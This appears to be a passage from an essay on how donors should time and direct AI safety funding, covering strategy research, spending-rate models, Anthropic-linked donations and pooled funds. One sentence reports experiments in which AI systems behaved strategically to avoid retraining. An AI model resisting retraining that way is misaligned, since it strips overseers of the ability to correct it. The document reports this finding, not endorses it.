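The public announcement of the survey contains none of the answers. Rethink Priorities put a summary in a separate folder, which it opened first to people who asked for access and later to anyone with the link, and it expects readers to follow its rules about sharing the contents. These rules make the survey less useful for building agreement, because the field can't openly debate findings that people aren't free to repeat, though they may be sensible if opponents could use the answers.

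Research has sometimes changed a specialist's mind about whether a policy is good. In early 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year later, he weakly expected such policies to do more harm than good, partly because new analyses suggested the subsidies would bring advanced AI closer. He added that further analysis could change his mind again. But Congress had already passed more than $50 billion in support for the chip industry in July 2022, so the new analyses would have come too late for anyone who funded them to influence that law.

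Much of the new clarity seems to have come from events, such as the release of ChatGPT between Muehlhauser's 2021 post and his list of policies. Berger and Oehlsen say people now agree more about some of the worst risks, and point to experiments in which AI systems behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Researchers could only run those experiments once the systems existed. A donor who held her money from 2020 to 2023 would have learnt a great deal without paying for any research, but she would have missed the chance to fund people early.

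### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Muehlhauser opens his 2020 post with the programme that dismantled Soviet warheads. In that case, donors paid for study before a government spent heavily. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a report by Ash Carter and his co-authors. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of material that could be used to make more, and more than a million people working at its nuclear facilities.

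Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Nunn and Lugar shortly before the report came out. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Carter helped draft the law, which the senators introduced before the end of the year. It provided hundreds of millions of dollars.

A modest sum for research came before a very large sum for action, which fits the argument for understanding first. But the researchers had an easier question than AI strategists do. Nearly everyone already wanted to keep the weapons away from terrorists, so Carter and his colleagues could concentrate on how to do it. They also had an answer ready within months, when the senators needed one.

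The report may have changed less than Nunn's praise suggests. In a later account that Muehlhauser quotes, Carter says the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them. If they would have introduced much the same law anyway, the foundations paid for a better or faster version of it, which could still have been worth the cost of a report. Muehlhauser cites the case only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and doesn't claim that AI presents a similar problem.

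AI donors can imitate part of this by paying for research on a decision that a particular government or company will soon have to make, and by introducing the researchers to the people making it. This is much easier than settling whether AI progress should be faster or slower, and it will be obvious if the research comes too late.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a donor has to choose between two opposed goals, such as speeding up AI development in her country and slowing it down. Backing the right goal gains 2 units of benefit, and backing the wrong one loses 2. If she acts now with a probability *p* of choosing rightly, the average result is

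2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2

At even odds, this is 0. If she is already 65% likely to be right, it is 0.6.

She could instead wait for research that raises her chance of choosing correctly to 70%, which would make her choice worth 0.8 on average. But the research has a 40% chance of finishing too late for her money to achieve anything, so waiting is worth 60% of 0.8, or 0.48. Waiting is therefore better than acting at even odds, but worse than acting with a 65% chance of being right. Acting now is better if her present chance is above 62%.

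| Chance of choosing rightly after research | Risk that it is too late | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if her present chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 0.96 | 74% |
| 70% | 40% | 0.48 | 62% |
| 70% | 80% | 0.16 | 54% |
| 55% | 40% | 0.12 | 53% |

If strategy research works as poorly as Muehlhauser reported in 2021, the last row may be the most realistic. It would then make sense for a donor to act on even a slight reason to prefer one goal. Nobody can measure the difference between a 60% and a 65% chance of being right about AI policy, so two careful donors with almost the same beliefs may reasonably do opposite things.

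The donor may also have a third choice, which is to fund a modest goal that is good on almost any view, such as better reporting of AI accidents. This might gain her 0.5 units with near certainty. That is slightly better than waiting, though backing the right side of the larger dispute would gain four times as much. If each side is equally likely to be right, a donor does better to look for goals like this than to pick a side.

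The 40% risk of being too late covers several possible events, such as a legislature voting before the research is finished or a company releasing a dangerous model. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser guessed that the period with the most important decisions about AI, if it comes this century, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. If it lasts only two years, a donor who waits three years for a research programme's results could miss all of it.

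If a donor's money is in AI company shares, it can also shrink while she waits. The first question for funders listed in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%. Another suggested that such a loss might not matter much, because donations would do far less good if AI had stalled. Donors should therefore care most about cases in which the shares collapse but AI remains dangerous.

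### The case for acting first

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that donors were already paying for too much research. He counted about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and about 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He compared the researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can make 1,000 builders more productive, but if only two people are building houses, it makes no sense for one of them to do nothing but survey.

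Green-Lowe thought the main problem was the incentives of AI companies, which people already understood well enough. A company that releases a model early keeps much of the profit, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. He wanted laws that would make a company consult an outside party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He thought almost any law of this kind would be better than none, so uncertainty about whether regulation helps was no longer a reasonable excuse for holding back.

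He also thought waiting would make advocates weaker, because people learn to persuade politicians by meeting them, not by writing papers. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working rules until October 2027, and that building that support first could delay them until about 2030.

Green-Lowe had an interest in the conclusion, because most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund his group and he expected its staff to lose their jobs soon. His count also relied on quick judgements from websites and job titles, and he didn't publish the list of people. But a ratio of two to one instead of 3.6 to one wouldn't affect his argument much.

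The comparison with surveyors works only if everyone already knows that the houses should be built there. If the site floods every spring, one surveyor who discovers this is worth more than all the builders, because each house built there adds to the loss. Likewise, if there is serious doubt about whether a policy helps, research on that doubt should come before a large campaign. This doesn't mean a field needs hundreds of researchers, since many of them work on other questions and one good study of the right question could be enough.

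His estimate of the benefits also depends on an assumed probability. He estimated that his group's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million, and assumed they had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. At $1 million a life, that chance is worth $1 trillion. Regulation would be an excellent bargain if it lowered the risk by that much, but someone who thinks the same law would help a less careful country take the lead could replace the 0.1% with a negative number.

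Green-Lowe expected opponents to appear whenever advocates introduced a serious bill, so delay wouldn't avoid them. Four large technology companies had a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so at least one would notice such a bill. Well-funded opponents did appear in the 2026 elections, which supports his prediction. He also thought advocates didn't change the total amount of opposition, but that looks doubtful because each network's fundraising responded to what the other did, and protests by OpenAI employees helped cost the industry's side $25 million.

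By taking part in those elections, donors also learnt how opponents respond, how voters feel about AI, and which races their money might influence. They could not have learnt as much from strategy research. But they did not learn whether the laws they wanted would lower existential risk. Donors should therefore expect to learn a lot by pursuing a goal they already know is good, but if they don't know that, they may only get better at pursuing the wrong one.

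A small trial can sometimes be worth more than waiting. Suppose the donor in the earlier example spends a tenth of her money on a trial at even odds, which on average neither gains nor loses anything. If the trial raises her chance of choosing rightly to 90%, and having staff in place cuts the risk of being too late to 20%, the remaining nine tenths are worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, compared with 0.48 for waiting for research. But the trial has to help show whether the goal is good, and in AI policy that is the hardest thing to learn from a trial.

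### Why Coefficient Giving expanded

Berger acknowledges in his letter that Coefficient Giving had little strategic clarity in its early years. It now expects to commit six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. The increase could mean that it has learned which goals to back, or that it thinks there is no time left to find out.

Coefficient Giving's clearest claim to better understanding concerns technical research. According to Berger's letter, staff saw in early 2025 that more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical. They concluded that the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research approaches. Coefficient Giving raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. That $111 million increase was about 60% of the growth in its AI safety commitments that year,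 if the two totals count grants in the same way.

Other specialists were less confident about the direction. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues wrote in *Expert Survey* (May 2025) that uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue was part of what held progress back. Both views can be right if many directions are worth funding but specialists don't agree on the best. A funder with plenty of money can then support dozens of them. The uncertainty matters more when the same few researchers could work on any of them, because choosing one project takes them away from another.

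Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the larger expansion in 2026: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the field has to be ready to use a wave of new donations that may be coming. Neither reason is that it now knows better which goals would help. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says most of the work would be worth doing even if AI takes longer, so urgency mainly affects how fast and how much it gives.

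Coefficient Giving still describes a lot of uncertainty about policy. Berger and Oehlsen say that because experts disagree about how policies would affect the risks, the funder tests several approaches and adjusts as it learns. In 2026, Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It spreads its money over work that seems good across many possible futures, which is close to what Bostrom recommended in 2014.

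Three of Coefficient Giving's best-known strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, also left in 2025, while its budget was growing. Berger thinks it is a good sign that other organisations can now employ such people, but he wants more researchers in-house who can turn their ideas into grants. He says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and a plan for what to fund. A donor who commissions strategy research should expect to pay for turning it into a funding plan as well.

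The grantmakers are now doing more of this themselves. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving has shifted towards identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them because it expects transformative AI sooner. Muehlhauser said many of his team's new hires would spend part of their time on strategy for particular areas, such as information security. So the funder is trying to improve its understanding of individual areas, rather than of the whole problem, while it spends.

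Some of its spending also funds research to improve understanding. Its $68 million for Epoch AI is more than twice what it gave the group over the previous four years, and much of the work is measuring how fast AI is improving and how it affects the economy. Those measurements can help other donors decide when to act, though they won't settle which policies are good.

The expansion seems to owe more to urgency than to new knowledge about goals, with technical research as the main exception. Urgency is a sound reason to stop waiting, but a donor still needs a reason to think her goal is more likely to help than to harm. In the example, raising the risk of being too late from 40% to 80% cuts the value of waiting from 0.48 to 0.16, but acting at even odds of helping or harming is still worth nothing. There is a good case that public data on AI progress and research that other teams can check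 are more likely to help. That case is harder to make for contested laws, and none of these statements from Coefficient Giving includes an estimate of how likely a policy goal is to backfire.

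## Give now or hold the money

A donor who waits to learn more can invest her money in the meantime. At a return of 7% a year, $1 million becomes nearly $2 million in ten years. But money given today can pay to train people and start organisations that later donors will need. And if dangerous AI arrives within those ten years, the $2 million may come too late.

If nothing else mattered, waiting one year would multiply the expected value of the money by

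*(1 + return) × (1 − chance that the money becomes useless that year)*

With a 7% return and a 2% chance, the result is 1.05, so the donor should wait. With a 10% chance it is 0.96, and she should give now. The calculation leaves out that a field can spend only so much well in one year, and that some work has to happen before other work can start. Both can matter more than the return.

### From people's time to money

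In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord addressed the question in terms of people's working time. He argued that we are "nearsighted" about the future, because it is harder to see what would help against a more distant danger. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that she chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

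Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains most by changing course early, and people who improve their skills early have longer to use them. Recruitment can compound, so an extra hour early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned "serial depth", meaning that some work must be done in sequence. He concluded that people should mostly build the movement and choose its direction first, and leave most specific research for later decades. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

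Unlike labour, money can be stored. A researcher who does nothing this year has lost the year, but a donor who gives nothing still has her money and can spend it later on whatever turns out to matter. Nearsightedness is therefore a better reason to hold money than to postpone work. The argument about growth also applies to money, but it can favour giving now. If a donor can pay for recruitment that makes the field grow by 20% a year, that is a better use of her money than shares that return 7%, at least until the people who are easiest to recruit have joined. Serial depth also favours early gifts, because an organisation founded in 2030 won't have five years' experience that year, however much donors give it.

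Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, added a reason to act early that depends on not knowing when AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared a case where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one where it arrives in the 50 years after that. Many people will have time to prepare for late AI, but only people working now can prepare for early AI. If extra work has diminishing returns, the case with fewer workers gains more from each of them. His formula was

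*value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (p<sub>early</sub> ÷ p<sub>late</sub>) × (n<sub>early</sub> ÷ n<sub>late</sub>) × (r<sub>late</sub> ÷ r<sub>early</sub>)*

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is all the work that people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. He collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. By the median guesses, early AI was only 0.22 times as likely, but today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable even though early AI was much less likely.

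Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite, that work done today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in the total persists. In that model he compared only the probabilities and the amount of work already done, which gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

Eleven of his 20 years have passed, and forecasters now expect AI sooner. If someone now thinks the two cases equally likely and keeps his other inputs, the models give 15 and 3, and both favour preparing for early AI. The other inputs have surely changed too, because the field receives far more money than it did in 2015. Part of the argument is even stronger for a donor than it was for researchers, because she can spend the money she keeps on preparing for late AI, but not on preparing for early AI once it has arrived.

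### Patient philanthropy

Some donors would invest most of their money for decades or even centuries and give it when it can do the most good. The economist Philip Trammell has developed the theory behind this approach, called "patient philanthropy". Most people would rather have money now than later, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A donor who cares equally about people helped today and people helped in 2126 collects that payment without minding the wait. At 5% a year above inflation, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century.

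The argument for holding the money works only if returns outpace any rise in the cost of doing good, the fund survives wars, taxes, theft and trustees who change its purpose, and good uses for the money remain. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes Trammell's models as assuming constant interest, diminishing returns, and a low discount rate that allows for existential risk. The discount rate is how much less a donor values a benefit for each year it is delayed, for instance because a catastrophe might happen first.

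In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit, and the best share of the fund to spend each year equals the donor's discount rate. A donor with a discount rate of 0.5% spends $5,000 a year from each million dollars in the fund, and one with a rate of 10% spends $100,000. The return on investments doesn't affect this share, because two effects cancel. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes later budgets larger, so an extra dollar does less good later.

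AI can greatly raise the discount rate, because money for preventing an AI catastrophe may be useless once the decisive systems exist. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Ord's median is 12 years away, which implies an average chance of about 6% a year that such AI arrives, so by the simple rule a donor who agrees with him should spend about 6% of her money a year. Kokotajlo's median is four years away, which raises both figures to about 16%.

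Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a fund that invests donations so it can give later to protect the long-term future. The fund began inside the organisation's British charity with $1 million from founding supporters. A committee of people who study the timing of giving manages it, and Founders Pledge hopes to develop it over ten years and eventually make it independent.

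Someone worried mainly about AI in the next decade has little reason to use such a fund. But Ord thinks transformative AI could credibly arrive anywhere from 3 to 100 years from now, and he gives about a 10% chance that it takes even longer. A donor who agrees might reasonably keep a small part of her money in case it arrives very late, when today's donors and perhaps their organisations will be gone.

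### Cook and Corlouer's model

The simple rule treats all spending alike. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model, in which one funder controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk. The funder chooses how much to spend each year, aiming to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, turns out well. The model tracks three stocks.

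1. Money, *M*, earns a return *r* and falls with spending on research, *x<sub>R</sub>*, and on influence, *x<sub>I</sub>*. Its yearly change is *rM − x<sub>R</sub> − x<sub>I</sub>*. The return starts at 20% a year, the rate at which the movement's wealth had recently grown, and drifts down towards 8.5%.
2. Research, *R*, includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. With the values Cook chose, its yearly change is *x<sub>R</sub>*<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.03*R*. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research, and about half of the existing stock becomes useless every 23 years.
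3. Influence, *I*, is the funder's sway over how people develop AGI, through laws or personal connections. Its yearly change is *c* × *x<sub>I</sub>*<sup>0.2</sup> × *I*<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.25*I*. Influence is easier to gain for people who already have some, but half of it disappears in under three years. The factor *c* falls as competitors arrive, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs 50 times as much as it did at the start.

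The model treats the funder's preparedness as a combination of research and influence, each of which can partly replace the other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, further preparation helps a lot, and beyond some point more adds little. For each future year, the model multiplies the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, then adds up the results. It also discounts later years by 2% a year to allow for other disasters, so a success in 2100 counts for about a fifth as much as one in 2022.

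The exponents are a reason for a funder not to save everything for a final rush. Ignoring interest and decay, $400 million spread evenly over four years produces about 2.6 times as much new research as the same sum spent in one year. The funder also shouldn't buy all her influence early, because it decays quickly, or leave it all until the end, because it is getting more expensive.

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine cases. The table gives the share of capital to spend in an average year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is how much the best plan improves the discounted chance of success, compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

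| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium (10%) | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard (4%) | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% to 6.5% (2%) |

One analysis concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, although they were spending at most 3%. In most cases, the best spending plan was 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. These gains are relative, so a 10% improvement would raise a 30% chance of success to 33%.

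When the problem is hard, the S-shaped curve makes the funder's best schedule depend on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI is probably far off, she saves until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If it is probably close, she can't wait, so she spends as fast as she usefully can. The benefit of following the model also varies. A funder who ignored it and spent 4% a year would lose almost nothing if the problem were hard and the median date for AGI were 2050. She would give up a large part of her chance of success if the problem were of medium difficulty and the median date were 2030.

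All these results depend on about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes, and for some that was all. He later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for a plan that did well across them. The best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few simulations, but this version is a better guide for a donor who doesn't know which row or column of the table applies to her.

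The model's starting sum of $4 billion was wrong within weeks. Cook had taken a share of the movement's $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the model came out. Cook and Corlouer had calculated that a loss of that size, half the money, would lower the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%, and that ten times the money would raise it to 67%. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and it leaves out research that other people pay for, an omission Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness.

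### Why Dickens's model spends less

Michael Dickens, whose model of alignment research and policy work was discussed earlier, also modeled when donors should give. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. In the model, nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If donors have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives. Otherwise, everyone dies.

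If the median date for AGI is about 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If AGI is probably a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If the median date is only ten years away, it is to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't come. Cook and Corlouer's funder, with a median date eight years away, spends 25% to 35% a year.

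Most of the difference probably comes from the models' assumptions about leftover money. In Dickens's model, donors can still do good with it after AGI, and the benefit rises with the logarithm of the amount left. Suppose a donor with $100 million could raise the chance of survival from 90% to 90.1% by spending the second half. She would spend it if she cared only about survival, but she might keep it if she also valued what she could do with $50 million in a world that will probably survive anyway. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. Dickens did the same in an earlier draft, and the donors then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything they had.

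The models also differ in how quickly donors can turn money into research. Dickens assumes they can do it instantly with any amount, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending a lot at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder loses most of the benefit if she spends that way, so she has to start sooner. Their assumption is closer to what happened at the FTX Future Fund, whose staff could not find enough good projects in a few months.

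Whether leftover money matters depends on the donor and on the world after AGI. It could do a lot of good if poverty and animal suffering remain and money still buys things, but almost none if AI makes everyone rich or governments take over the economy. A donor who only wants to lower existential risk should give it little weight, which pushes her towards Cook and Corlouer's higher spending rates. But Cook's best constant rate under uncertainty, 4% to 6%, is close to Dickens's 5% for early AI, and Dickens, too, guessed that donors who care about the long-term future were probably spending too slowly.

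### Gifts made before the Anthropic money arrives

Neither model allows for a sudden influx of new donors, which is the main issue for timing in 2026. A year before Anthropic's listing, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, raised this issue in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He argued that many Anthropic employees shared his priorities and might soon have billions of dollars to give. He expected that charities short of money would then be short of people and experience instead, so a gift made beforehand would do more good, especially if it helped a group prepare to use larger sums.

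He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget if given now, but only 1% to next year's if held. If each doubling of the budget produces the same benefit, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year.

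Giving everything now can be better even if the $10 million is unlikely to arrive. Suppose that without the new donors the charity would again receive $1 million from others next year. Giving everything now is then better if the $10 million has more than about a 10% chance of arriving, or 19% if the donor could earn a 10% return by waiting.

Several readers of Kaufman's post doubted that the money would come. One put the chance that Anthropic would list by the end of 2028 at 30%, and another warned that few young people who become rich give most of it away. Anthropic has since listed, but whether the money will be given away is still uncertain. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are tech donors who do give on a large scale, but the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO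 raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Most of the money also isn't available yet. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders face restrictions for up to 180 days and the co-founders for up to 365, though some of the founders' shares may become available at around 180 days. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Employees may also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so a donation made in 2027 might not reach a working charity until 2035.

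Kaufman's window therefore probably stays open until at least spring 2027. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they acted on his argument by drawing on savings to give 81% (Kaufman 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*).

One reader replied that big funders should already have moved money from years when it does less good to years when it does more. Coefficient Giving has grown sixfold since 2024, partly, it says, to prepare for new donors, which suggests that it is doing some of this. The more it succeeds, the weaker Kaufman's argument becomes. If others give the charity in his example $5 million this year instead of $1 million, $100,000 given now does only about twice as much good as $100,000 given later.

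The argument is also weaker for some groups than for others. Anthropic's employees are unlikely to fund campaigns to halt AI development, and METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. The new money gives donors to such groups less reason to hurry. Donors to groups that do expect the money can help most by paying for managers, training and recruitment. Under the earlier formula for a field's output, a tenfold increase in money doubles the value of each additional skilled person.

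### Wealth in AI shares, and the case for aiming later

Employees and founders of AI companies face a different choice from Kaufman's, because the money they could hold is in their companies' shares. These will probably rise if AI advances quickly and may fall if it stalls, so holding them should give donors the most money when the danger is closest. Donors would also have the least time to spend it then, which weakens the case for holding.

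Suppose a donor has $10 million in such shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares triple in value, but she can spend only a quarter of the money well in time, or $7.5 million. If AI stalls, the shares fall by half, to $5 million. With these invented numbers, giving $10 million today is better in both cases, unless she learns enough by waiting to spend the later money much more effectively. Otherwise, holding the shares is better in the fast case only if she can spend more than a third of the money well.

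*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought thinks funders should concentrate on dates nearer 2035. People often argue that donors and researchers should concentrate on the earliest case because the risk is higher and fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought thinks that may be right for experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start work today.

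One reason is that funders have too little time before 2027 to train the people and start the organisations they would need to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. By 2035 they could have built up the field, and they might be able to use AI systems as researchers, which would let them spend far more without finding more people. Their money and knowledge would also have had longer to grow.

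The other reason is that a future without an AI takeover may be worth more if the change comes later. Humanity could avoid a takeover and still end up with a handful of people in control of everything, or suffer a war or an engineered pandemic. On a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1, Forethought's two sets of guesses put the value of a future without a takeover at 0.21 and 0.044 if the change comes in 2027, and at 0.27 and 0.068 if it comes in 2035. By these numbers, preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 case. If the two dates are equally likely, working on the 2027 case is therefore better only if it reduces the risk of takeover by 29% to 54% more than working on the 2035 case would.

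Forethought calls its article a rough research note and says its ranking could have been reversed if it had made the estimates on another day. The article's practical argument about spending is stronger than its numbers. It fits the shortage of grantmakers, and it applies most to the very rich. A donor with $100,000 can, within months, find a group that will use it well. A tenth of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge would give AI risk about $12 billion. Spending 5% of that in a year would mean granting $600 million. Spending 30% would mean granting $3.6 billion, which would require between 36 and 120 more grantmakers at Muehlhauser's figures.

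A donor who wants to fund work aimed at 2035 may need to give some of the money well before then. Forethought notes that donors can't always postpone such work without losing something, and Ord lists projects that take years to produce results, such as starting a research field, building an organisation or training students. Giving What We Can, which he helped found in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk already lean heavily towards early dates, perhaps too heavily. A donor who agrees with him should give some money now to projects that take years. She should invest most of what she keeps for the 2030s in something other than AI shares, because a long wait gives today's leading companies more time to crash or fall behind.

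She may also want a reserve for an emergency. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a short period in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10% of their money in the last six months raised the discounted chance of success by 36%. It also made it worthwhile to spend faster beforehand, perhaps because existing research and influence make the last-minute money more effective. A reserve in Anthropic shares might be slow to use because, according to Mint, many employees will have to schedule each sale at least 60 days in advance after the early opportunities to sell. That is a third of those six months.

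## Funds that give on donors' behalf

Most people who worry about AI can't tell a good research proposal from a bad one, but they can give to a pooled fund, which collects money from many donors and has specialists decide who gets it.

EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks most individual donors achieve more by giving through a fund. A donor searching alone tends to find organisations that have publicity staff, and these organisations often need her money least. A fund that receives thousands of applications also hears from unknown founders, such as one who needs $25,000 to try an idea. It also already has systems for checks, payments and reports. EA Funds concedes that a well-informed, well-connected donor may sometimes choose better.

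A fund also separates donors from recipients, so a researcher with a grant from one doesn't have to please any particular donor, and may not know who the donors are. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI used this arrangement when they and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund that began in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund was managed at first by a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down.

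### How the funds choose

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The fund estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of independent research and career changes. Its managers mostly worked part-time and spent the rest of their week on research, policy or running organisations. The fund preferred this because it thought full-time grantmakers rarely gain deep knowledge of the work they judge.

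EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why the managers decided to close the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to policy, had created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He found himself shaping his choices around what the Centre could handle. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable. Parikh thinks spending billions well depends more on having people who notice important ideas that others have missed than on having more hours to judge applications, whose shortage Muehlhauser considers the largest obstacle.

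About a quarter of the remaining $3.7 million goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. EA Funds says the new fund's grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports that explain some of its choices and to include confidential grants only in the totals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve "recommenders" took part in its 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each estimated how valuable money would be to each applicant, and how that value would fall as the applicant received more.

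Suppose a recommender rates the first dollar to group A at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and rates the first dollar to group B at 6. The first $80,000 she controls goes to A, because A's next dollar is worth more than 6 until then. After that, the software splits her money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both groups. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way to determine how much money each one controls, and he can adjust the final amounts.

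A group therefore needs strong support from at least one recommender, but not from a majority. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, and all but $12,000 of it came from the three recommenders in a track concerned with AI and freedom. The process also includes an artificial recommender that averages everyone's ratings, to give some weight to the general view. It accounted for about a tenth of the $34.3 million recommended in the round.

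The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says a grant round lasts six to eight months, and it planned to announce this year's $20 million to $40 million between September and the end of November. To shorten the wait, it lets trusted people approve smaller "speculation grants", which most groups receive within a month of approval. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, uses the fund's method for several funders at once, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold a round about every three months.

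Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants, and it has turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Across all its causes, it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. In AI safety, it has mostly advised donors individually. It draws up a list of possible grants for each donor, quarterly or annually, and invites people who can give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

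Someone with $1,000 to donate had fewer options in late 2026, after Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, closed the fund it ran for everyone else. More than 2,000 people had given to that fund since 2022, and it had granted over $3.5 million, according to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026). Longview still has private funds for larger donors, and it sends reports on them only to those donors so that it can make riskier or confidential grants.

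These closures also affected a Giving What We Can fund that had passed its money to the two closing funds, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Its staff approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for them to evaluate. Some or all of the donations received since October will therefore wait until the staff finish more evaluations in early 2027. A donor who thinks the next two years matter most may prefer to give to an unevaluated fund now.

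### When a gift only frees a larger funder's money

Suppose a safety group needs $1 million, and a large funder plans to pay all of it. If a donor gives the group $100,000, the funder pays only $900,000, and the group does what it would have done anyway. This is called displacement. The funder now has another $100,000 for its next project, so the donor has in effect given the money to that project.

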